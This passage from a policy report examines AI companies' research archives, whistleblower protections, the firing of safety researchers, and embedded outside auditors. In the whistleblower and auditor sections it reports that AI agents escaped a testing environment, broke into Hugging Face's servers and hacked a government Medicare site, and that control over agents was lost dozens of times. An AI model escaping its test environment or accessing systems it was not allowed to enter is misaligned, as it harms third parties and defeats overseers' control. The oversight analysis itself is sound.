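Meta then agreed to pay $12 billion, and possibly up to $17.1 billion, to settle with 47 states, the District and two territories (Gathright, 2026, *D.C. Could Receive Up to $130 Million From Meta*). The District's court will therefore probably never decide whether Meta acted on the advice in the four documents. The dispute over privilege continued in other cases. Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* reports that in September a federal judge ordered Meta to review its privilege claims on 300 more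 documents, after plaintiffs' lawyers pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege.

An AI company can avoid much of this by keeping research and legal advice apart. Researchers save their results in the archive before any lawyer sees them. Lawyers comment in a separate document, which stays privileged. If the researchers change the text, the archive keeps both versions and records who made the edit, but not the advice behind it. The legal department can still commission research for a lawsuit, but it should not be able to take over a safety study already under way.

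### Privacy and security

An archive of real conversations is a privacy risk for as long as it exists. Most of the chatbot test avoids this problem because the researchers wrote the questions themselves. For studies of real users, the company can limit access to a few named people and log each time they open a file. It can also remove personal details and delete the originals after a fixed period, keeping a record of what it deleted and why.

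How much to delete depends on what others will need to check. In the earlier example, a classifier searched a million answers and missed 50 of the 500 dangerous ones. If the company kept the answers it flagged and a random 10,000 of the rest, the sample would have only about a 40% chance of containing even one of the missed answers. A sample of 100,000 would contain about five. Before the company deletes the originals, a second researcher should confirm that the stripped sample still supports the finding, because removing a patient's age or dose can make a dangerous answer look harmless.

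Security is a harder problem because the archive would hold working methods for getting around the model's safeguards, and perhaps the model itself, which thieves would want. Distributing full copies would increase the danger. The company can instead give an outside custodian an encrypted copy of the transcripts, logs and drafts, and split the key so that neither side can open it alone. The contract would state who can require them to open it, such as a court or the company's board. For the model, the custodian needs only a hash of the file. If each day's records also include the hash of the previous day's, nobody can remove an old entry without invalidating every later hash.

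A hash proves that a file has not changed since a certain date, but not that its contents were true. Industrial Bio-Test could have hashed the data it invented, and the files would have passed the check. The testing system should therefore save each run automatically as it happens. Auditors can then compare the archive with records that the safety team does not control, such as the company's logs of computing time. If the logs show 60 runs and the archive holds 50, someone has to explain the other ten. The FDA Group, a consultancy, describes a 2025 case in which FDA inspectors reviewed 67 studies at a testing laboratory and found data created after the fact, as well as activities that could not physically have happened at the same time.

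Permanent records may also make people less candid. Researchers who expect a hostile lawyer to read every draft may move their doubts to phone calls, where nobody can recover them. Sealing drafts unless there is a formal inquiry would help, as would limiting the full archive to studies the company must register. Some conversations will still go unrecorded, but the transcripts and settings will show what the test found.

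## Channels for raising concerns and protection from retaliation

Even a complete archive doesn't help if nobody with power over the product looks at it. Suppose the finding about the chatbot's dangerous medical advice is on file, the product team has done nothing, and the researcher has no right to publish. The researcher can still go to a manager, an anonymous channel inside the company, the board, a regulator, a legislator or the press. Those later in this list depend less on the company, but the researcher often has less legal protection when talking to them.

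### From the manager to the press

A manager can often fix a problem sooner than anyone else, without confidential information leaving the company. But the manager may also be responsible for the launch, and usually has a say in the researcher's pay and next assignment.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from members of Congress. According to the letter, which cites the New York Times, two employees had warned executives months before the break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, but were told that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. If that is right, the warning reached executives but changed nothing. The lawmakers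 add that OpenAI did not mention the warnings when it answered an earlier letter in August.

An anonymous channel can get a concern past a hostile manager, especially if an outside firm runs it and can pass questions back to the person who raised the concern. But if only five people worked on a study, executives can probably guess which of them complained, even without a name.

The board can delay a release or dismiss an executive, but taking a concern to it may look disloyal. In April 2024 OpenAI fired the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and a colleague (Woo and Palazzolo, *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). Aschenbrenner later said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had sent board members a memo criticising the company's security, and that OpenAI had given this as a reason for firing him. OpenAI denied that raising concerns with the board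 had led to his dismissal.

A regulator can demand documents and go to court, and it may act quickly on a tip, as the FDA did when it learned of Bayer's Trasylol study. But it has to know what to ask for. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, although the two counts may use different definitions. The complaint gives only the state's side, but it shows why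 an insider who can name the right document is useful to investigators.

Legislators can hold hearings and change the law, but individual members have less power to get answers from a company. In the letter that Constantin describes, 20 House Democrats put 11 sets of questions to OpenAI and asked for answers by November 13. Their party was then in the minority, so they could not issue a subpoena. Employees who talk to a legislator also take some legal risk, because a law that protects reports to "authorities" may not clearly cover reports to a member of Congress.

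The press and social media reach the most people. In September 2026 a researcher named Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public letter warning about AI. The letter drew more than 100 million views within days and brought three senators with very different views on AI together behind one bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that lawmakers called for new rules the same week. Coxon's main concern was that AI could escape human control, which he could explain without revealing a confidential result. A researcher with a specific finding has a harder choice, because the public has little reason to believe the warning without the data, but publishing the data may breach an employment contract and lead to a lawsuit.

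Researchers do not have to take these steps in order. A researcher who believes people will be hurt this week may need to call a regulator at once. But the company will usually ask later why the researcher did not raise the matter internally, so a short, dated email to a manager is worth sending when there is time.

### What it cost drug-company whistleblowers

*Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010) is the best-known study of what happens to people who report drug companies. It covers *qui tam* cases, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf and receives a share of any money recovered. With help from the Justice Department, the researchers identified 17 such cases against drug companies that settled between January 2001 and March 2009, according to Bankhead (2010). The settlements totaled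 more than $6 billion. Court records named 42 whistleblowers, and 26 agreed to an interview.

Of those 26, 22 were insiders, mostly employees of the companies they reported. Eighteen of the 22 went to the government only after failing to solve the problem inside the company by talking to their superiors, filing a complaint or both.

*For Drug Company Whistleblowers, Hardship Often Follows* (HealthDay, 2010) reports that 82% of the insiders said their employer had pressured them, including by firing, intimidating or blackballing them. Half of the 26 whistleblowers reported stress-related health problems. Their rewards ranged from $100,000 to $42 million, with a median of $3 million, but most thought the money small compared with the time they had spent and the damage to their careers. They gave ethical reasons for coming forward more often than financial ones. Kesselheim told Reuters that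 whistleblowers needed more support during a case (Emery, 2010, *Money not major incentive for whistle-blowers*).

Drug and Device Law Blog's *New England Journal of Medicine Strays* (2010) dismissed the study as a summary of conversations with 26 people. The sample is small, and people may describe their motives generously. A bigger problem is that every case ended in a settlement, so the study left out people who went through the same ordeal and got nothing. It also left out employees whose managers listened and fixed the problem, because they had no reason to sue. The study therefore shows how badly things can go for a whistleblower who turns out to have a strong case, but not how often internal complaints work.

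Rewards probably did more to compensate whistleblowers than to motivate them, and most AI researchers could not count on receiving one. *Qui tam* suits under the False Claims Act require fraud against the government. Drug companies can commit such fraud because public insurance pays for medicines, but the invented chatbot's bad advice harms patients without defrauding the government. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also pays for tips that lead to large penalties, but only when they concern violations of securities law, such as lying to investors about safety.

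### Dinesh Thakur and Ranbaxy

Dinesh Thakur took most of these steps at Ranbaxy, an Indian generic drug maker. Katherine Eban told the story in *Dirty Medicine* (2013), an investigation for Fortune. In 2004 Thakur's boss, Raj Kumar, asked him to find out whether the data Ranbaxy had given regulators around the world were real. Thakur's team found invented and manipulated test results for many products. Kumar presented the findings to a board committee, to no effect, and resigned.

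Thakur stayed on for a few months. The company then accused him of looking at pornography on his office computer, which he denied, and he resigned in 2005. That August he wrote to the FDA under a false name. Inspections followed, but the agency did not block imports of more than 30 Ranbaxy drugs until September 2008. In May 2013 a Ranbaxy subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and the company agreed to pay $500 million. Thakur received about $48 million.

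The concern reached the board within months, through the proper channel and with evidence from the company's own files, but the directors did not act. Even a regulator with the power to inspect factories took three years to stop the imports, and Thakur had no salary from Ranbaxy while he waited. He did have an advantage that an AI researcher may lack, because giving false data to a drug regulator is plainly illegal.

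### The law in December 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the most specific protection for AI workers in the United States. It applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would usually qualify, but a contractor would not, nor would a salesperson who happened to learn of a serious risk.

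These employees may report a violation of the act, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. They need only reasonable cause to believe that either exists. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

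Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous channel for these employees. They must update the reporter monthly on the investigation and inform their officers and directors of reports at least quarterly, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report. The act sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, so a company could tell the reporter every month that the case is still under review. The board may not hear of a serious finding until it is almost three months old.

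New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. It has no whistleblower protection, but New York workers can instead use section 740 of the state's labour law, which covers all industries. Section 740 protects current and former employees, and some contractors, who report activity they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". They must usually try to tell their employer before going to a public body.

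The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff. A company must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months, but whistleblowers can go straight to the authorities. The directive also protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. Since November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office has run a reporting tool that accepts encrypted, anonymous reports and lets the office ask the sender questions. Anyone can use the tool, but European law might not stop an American employer from firing a researcher in San Francisco who does.

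The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill several of these gaps. It would protect employees and contractors nationwide, let them seek reinstatement and double back pay, and prevent companies from making them sign these rights away.

| Law | Who has protection | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who work on critical safety risks | Violations of the act, or serious danger from a catastrophic risk |
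| New York's section 740 | Current and former employees, some contractors | Violations of any law, or serious danger to public health or safety |
| EU directive | Employees, contractors, applicants, former staff | Breaches of the AI Act and many other EU laws |
| Federal bill (not in force) | Employees and contractors | Violations of federal law related to AI, security lapses, or failure to respond to a serious danger from AI |

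### When the danger is legal

Most whistleblower law developed to expose crime and fraud. AI companies can do many dangerous things without breaking any law, such as shortening a safety test, releasing a model that flatters unstable people or ignoring a researcher's forecast. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies made this complaint in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, writing that "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated".

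Legal protection for the researcher in the chatbot case depends heavily on the state. New York's section 740 might well protect a report of dangerous advice to 5,000 people a week, because that is a serious danger to public health. California's SB 53 probably would not, because scattered bad advice is not a catastrophic risk as the act defines it. California's general whistleblower law covers workers in every industry, but it requires reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a law or regulation.

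A company's advertising may provide the legal violation that a researcher must report to be protected. The attorney general's case against OpenAI relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and accuses the company of misleading people about its safeguards. If the chatbot's maker had advertised its medical advice as thoroughly tested and safe, the researcher could report a misleading claim. The researcher might have no protection for reporting the same finding if the company had said nothing, which makes little sense because the risk to patients is the same.

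Protecting reports of serious danger even when no one has broken a law would close the gap left by laws that cover only reports of illegal conduct. Employers object that "danger" is vague and that any disagreement about a launch could become a protected disclosure. New York's law partly addresses this objection by requiring a reasonable belief that the danger is specific and substantial. A researcher who could point to a registered test and a measured rate would easily meet that standard, but one who only thought that the company was moving too fast probably would not.

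### OpenAI's non-disparagement terms

Companies can also use contracts to keep people quiet. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. People who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, left without signing and expected to give up shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

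Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents containing the clause, some of which Altman had signed. His signature does not prove that he knew about the clause, because a chief executive may well sign papers without reading every page. OpenAI removed the terms and told former employees that it would not enforce them unless both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

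A threat to take people's shares works when they sign and stay silent, and the company then has no reason to carry it out. So even if Altman's statement that OpenAI never took anyone's shares is true, it doesn't address most of the harm. In July 2024, whistleblowers also complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to do so.

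Anthropic had used similar clauses in some severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged this in July 2024 and said the company would not enforce the clauses against people who raised safety concerns. In both cases the terms changed only after outsiders began asking about them.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026

OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in the autumn of 2026. On October 8 they published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. OpenAI answered the next day that the dismissals followed "a thorough investigation" that found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company also said the dismissals "were not about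 safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He says the company told him, in person but not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, but it did not link the dismissals to METR or the breach, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

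Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing documents, checked with his managers and coordinated with board members and senior executives. Wang says OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked IT to remove it, but IT failed to do so, by her account. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

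OpenAI also reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found auto-deleting Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company. They also deny being the source of a September article in The Information about a new OpenAI model that may be harder to monitor, and say the article hurt their efforts to limit such designs.

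Disappearing messages are a fair reason for suspicion, because the company can't check what its staff sent. But they are also an ordinary privacy setting and don't prove that anyone sent a secret. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing confidential work or weakening its position in a lawsuit, but outsiders have seen only its conclusion.

Some of these claims would be easy to check. Wang's request to remove her access should be in the IT department's records, and her warning to the executive should be in an inbox. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the three write that rules for the Hugging Face investigation were "being developed in real time". A dated copy of the rules would show who is right. Someone independent of the managers who fired the three could examine these documents in confidence and report whether they support the dismissals.

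SB 53 might not help the researchers much, even if their account is entirely accurate. It protects employees who report a danger to certain people, but those people do not include outside evaluators such as METR or other safety groups. The researchers would have a stronger case if they could show that OpenAI fired them partly for warning their managers about a catastrophic risk.

Whatever OpenAI's reasons, the dismissals may discourage others. Wang wrote that colleagues would conclude that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. Nobody has measured whether they did. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by setting out in writing how staff may work with outsiders, as the letter asks. It could also promise to give written reasons and have a board committee review the decision before it dismisses any safety researcher who has recently raised a concern or worked with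 an auditor.

### What the companies' policies promise

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. It offers staff an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation and confirms that they may report to government agencies. In 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, found that OpenAI was the only leading developer to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Publishing a policy helps because employees can read it on a computer their employer doesn't control before they complain, and can show it to a lawyer.

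In the same month, Anthropic added commitments to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff can anonymously tell the Responsible Scaling Officer if the company may be breaking that policy, and Anthropic promises not to retaliate. It also promises that no non-disparagement clause will stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists. This rules out the kind of secret agreement that OpenAI used. But the channel covers only breaches of that policy, and the officer who receives reports also helps decide whether the company's risk assessments are good enough.

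Google's published code of conduct forbids retaliation against workers who report a possible violation of the code, company policy or the law. The code is a general one for a very large company, so it gives a safety researcher little guidance on a model that is dangerous but breaks no rule.

A company can usually change its own policy against retaliation, and it investigates complaints about itself. Employees would therefore be better protected if their contracts prohibited retaliation and let an outside arbitrator decide disputes. It would also help if each company published how many concerns it received, how long it took to resolve them, and how many of the people who raised them still worked there a year later. A company that received few concerns might have to combine several years of data to avoid identifying anyone.

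### The risk of leaks

The main objection to wide protection is that it could shield people who leak secrets. The fear is reasonable. The Free Press Journal reported that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, would be worse than leaking a memo, because the thief could run the model without its safeguards. An employee who stole them could later claim to have been exposing a danger.

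But a whistleblower almost never needs to disclose model weights. To report the chatbot's bad advice, the researcher needs only the rate, the test method and a few examples. Protection can cover those details and exclude weights, working attack methods and private conversations. It can also depend on the recipient. An employee could be protected when sending confidential details to a regulator or an agreed outside reviewer, but protected when speaking to the press only if those channels had failed or the danger was immediate, much as in the EU.

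Since 2016, US trade secret law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Congress could extend this immunity to reports of serious dangers that are not illegal.

The archive can reduce the risk further by letting the researcher report a concern without copying or taking any files. The researcher gives the regulator the study's entry number and date, and the regulator demands the records from the company. If the company has deleted them, the hash held by the outside registrar will show that they once existed. This works only if the regulator has the power to demand records and is willing to use it.

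Narrow protection can lead to leaks. An employee with no safe way to reach a regulator may stay silent, or may send a journalist far more than necessary. Some of the most valuable warnings will be about security. The federal bill would protect an employee who reported that a company was guarding its model weights poorly. Such a report is one of the few ways outsiders could learn of the problem before the weights are stolen.

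## Giving outside auditors access to internal findings

Outside auditors, whom AI companies often call evaluators or assessors, examine a company's safety evidence and report on it. With the company's permission, they can look for the same information that a whistleblower would risk their job to disclose. But the company still controls how much they see and often has a say in what they publish.

### What an auditor needs

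An auditor who has only a company's published report can check its reasoning but not what it leaves out. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in 2025, it also used unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Internal documents that predate an audit are especially useful because nobody wrote them with an auditor in mind. Interviews help the auditor learn which documents to ask for. The EPA couldn't demand 3M studies it had never heard of, but a conversation with the right 3M chemist might have revealed them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that employees "help you find your blind spots" (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

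Auditors also need raw data, because summaries can contain mistakes. METR (2026) found one in the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on whether the company's models could automate research and development. Anthropic had surveyed employees about their use of the model, and its summary counted one missing answer as a negative answer. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. It judged the evidence in the original report inadequate.

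Access to unreleased models matters because some of the worst incidents happen before release. Outside testers used to get a model shortly before it was released. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing at that stage could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. The OpenAI agent that hacked the Australian Medicare site was also running internally.

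An audit can take up much of the time between model releases. Gomez and colleagues cited an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. At that rate, six weeks of testing takes up more than a third of the interval. An auditor who starts on release day and spends another six weeks writing will finish about four weeks before the next model comes out.

The auditor also needs a right to publish. Without one, the company can treat the audit as another internal study and keep the result to itself.

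For the invented chatbot, an auditor would want the list of registered tests on medical advice, the transcripts and settings of every run, a private conversation with the researcher who found the fault, and access to the next model before its release. The auditor could then check the rate of one dangerous answer in 2,000 and see whether the next model was any better. An auditor given only the product team's summary might learn that the chatbot sometimes "gave incomplete guidance".

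### What makes an auditor independent

An auditor who depends on a company's money has a reason to avoid upsetting that company. METR relies on donations, and it announced in its *Updates* in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Losing a company's goodwill would therefore hurt METR less than it would hurt a small consultancy. But METR acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have given it access to their models and tokens, the units in which companies measure and bill for model use.

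Owning shares creates a similar conflict. The chair of VIGOR's monitoring committee, for example, owned Merck stock. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

The prospect of future business is harder to rule out. Goodfire, one of the assessors that OpenAI chose in November 2026, studies the internal workings of AI models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned OpenAI down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a firm that a client might later buy or hire for more work has an unusually strong reason to stay on good terms with that client.

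An unpaid auditor may still want the company to invite it back. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts staff from AI labs. Gyges notes that an accountant with comparable ties might have to step aside.

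METR's published work is evidence to the contrary. In May 2026, METR called part of Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and in November it disagreed with the company again on whether Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold. Both findings were unwelcome, but METR also concluded both times that the risk of a catastrophe was low. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an auditor in this position finds a danger that should stop a profitable release.

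The company usually also chooses its own auditor, and may choose a friendly one. OpenAI even approves each person whom one assessor, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, sends to its offices. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds for rejecting someone who will see trade secrets, but OpenAI could also use this power to keep out a persistent critic. A contract could require the company to give the auditor written reasons for each rejection, and let the auditor publish how many people the company rejected.

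### Inspectors with legal powers

In the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work alongside employees inside some banks. The two roles are more alike in their daily work than in their powers.

US law gives examiners of national banks access to all of a bank's affairs and lets them question its officers under oath. If they find a dangerous practice, their agency can order the bank to stop it. FDA inspectors can enter and inspect drug factories, and refusing them entry is illegal. Banks and drug companies cannot choose their inspectors or dismiss them after a bad report.

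METR can do none of this at Anthropic. It can't compel an employee to answer, and Anthropic could decline individual requests during METR's assessment that autumn (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could announce that it had lost access. This would embarrass the company, especially after Amodei's promise, but it wouldn't get METR the documents. The EU's AI Act comes closer to the bank model because it lets the AI Office demand access to a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

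Bank examiners' reports on individual banks are normally confidential, so depositors learn little from them unless the regulator takes public action. METR has no power to stop anything, but it has the advantage of being able to warn people outside the company.

Inspectors with legal powers can still miss a problem. An FDA agent visited Cetero Research for years before a former employee's allegation led him to the tampering. Inspections work better when someone inside can tell the inspector where to look, so auditors need private contact with staff as well as access to files.

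### The arrangements of autumn 2026

Three promises preceded the arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in the autumn. According to Anthropic, companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A short audit of a single subject could satisfy that pledge. In September Amodei went further and committed Anthropic to "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team of embedded evaluators. Sam Altman pledged on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same.

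Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving METR this kind of access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR evaluators received company equipment and workspace. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. The company is also working with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but it gives evaluators other than METR less access and narrower rights to publish.

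On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each assessor has its own subject and terms.

| Term | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Assessing the company's risks, with employee-like access | **Apollo:** whether models work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice<br>**METR:** misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type, then its monitoring<br>**Transluce:** quality of the company's own alignment tests<br>**Goodfire:** the internal workings of models |
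| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Apollo four months; Transluce six weeks from early December |
| Staff | Six | Six from Apollo; OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff |
| Payment | METR relies on donations | Transluce takes none, but OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require cuts but cannot veto a report | OpenAI can ask for cuts to confidential information |
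| Delay | Unclear | OpenAI can ask for publication to wait |
| Disputes | Unclear | Transluce can appeal to executives, then to a board committee |
| Disclosing limits | METR can reveal that cuts were made and whether they mattered | Apollo and Transluce can explain how limits and cuts affected their conclusions |

The OpenAI assessors will see a lot that outsiders normally don't. Depending on the assessment, they can get source code, training data, records from monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from different stages of training. Transluce will see the raw reasoning that models write before they answer, and many transcripts from earlier tests. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is assessing. Goodfire's main audience, by contrast, is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work, although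 Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

Some of the publication terms are good models for other contracts. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable", and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo calls this right "meta-transparency" and describes it in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) as essential to the pilot. Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If OpenAI withheld the failed runs of a safety test, for example, readers could still learn that Transluce had asked for them.

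Two other terms could keep an important finding from the public. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models, even if it finds one that behaves as dangerously as the model that broke into the Medicare site. It would still give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee also hears appeals over access and redactions, but because it is part of OpenAI's own governance, it is a weaker safeguard than an arbitrator chosen by both sides.

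The other term bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, since an employee may be wrong or know only part of a story. But if an engineer told Apollo that a manager had stopped the study of dangerous medical advice, OpenAI could refuse to confirm it, and Apollo might then have to find a document that proved it. Apollo may disclose a refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. A dated list of abandoned studies would help, because Apollo could check the engineer's account against it without OpenAI's confirmation.

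### Criticism of OpenAI's pilot

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, NPR reported that many AI safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Von Arx said that its scope was very narrow and that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None of them could read the company's internal Slack. Von Arx compared their position to that of an "employee" who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

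Transluce describes its own access as "not comparable to" that of an employee. Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion, though he praised the choice of assessors and was glad that the pilot was happening at all. He found plausible OpenAI's claim that it had met its commitments under the White House accord, but noted that its announcement left out Altman's stronger pledge.

The limits on conversations may do the most damage. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An employee with a complaint about management would have to reveal it to the company before speaking to the assessor. Few people are likely to do that, particularly after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn, including METR's main technical contact. OpenAI also chooses which employees to approve, though those employees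 may still be candid.

OpenAI says in its defence that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time and share what it learns. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

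One argument for starting with a short pilot is that it lets both sides test their security before the company gives outsiders more access. Outsiders with access to model checkpoints and source code could leak them or have them stolen. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, although it believed that they had reached no sensitive information. These risks justify controls on copying files and taking them off site, but they are a weaker reason for OpenAI to monitor which employees approach an assessor.

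Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details. The terms of that assessment will show whether the pilot was a first step towards what Altman promised or a replacement for it.

### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that an auditor with unusually good access can learn a lot, though little of it may reach the public. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. This matters because an AI system that helps build a better one could set off a cycle of ever faster improvement, leaving people less time to notice and correct problems.

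METR had access from August 12 to October 29, according to Brinsa. It saw benchmark scores for Anthropic's unreleased models and internal measurements from their training, and it interviewed researchers who could explain them. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that AI now let them try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the faster progress. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected.

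Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applied to well-specified tasks, those with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. Not everyone on the team agreed, and the benchmarks allowed for a wide range of estimates:

| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
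| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2 times the earlier pace; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |
| Main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same scores, with other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Staff's own sense of how much faster they worked with AI | About 12 times |

Progress that took a year at the earlier pace would take about nine months at 1.3 times the speed, six months at twice the speed and four months at three times the speed. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions about difficulty. METR said that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look steeper than it was.

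The staff's figure came from informal polls on Slack, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. It also may not reflect how much faster whole experiments get done, since an engineer who sets one up 12 times faster may still wait just as long for the training run to finish. Interviews and polls are most useful when an auditor can compare them with measurements.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation for the increase. It estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October, but called this figure subjective and very uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

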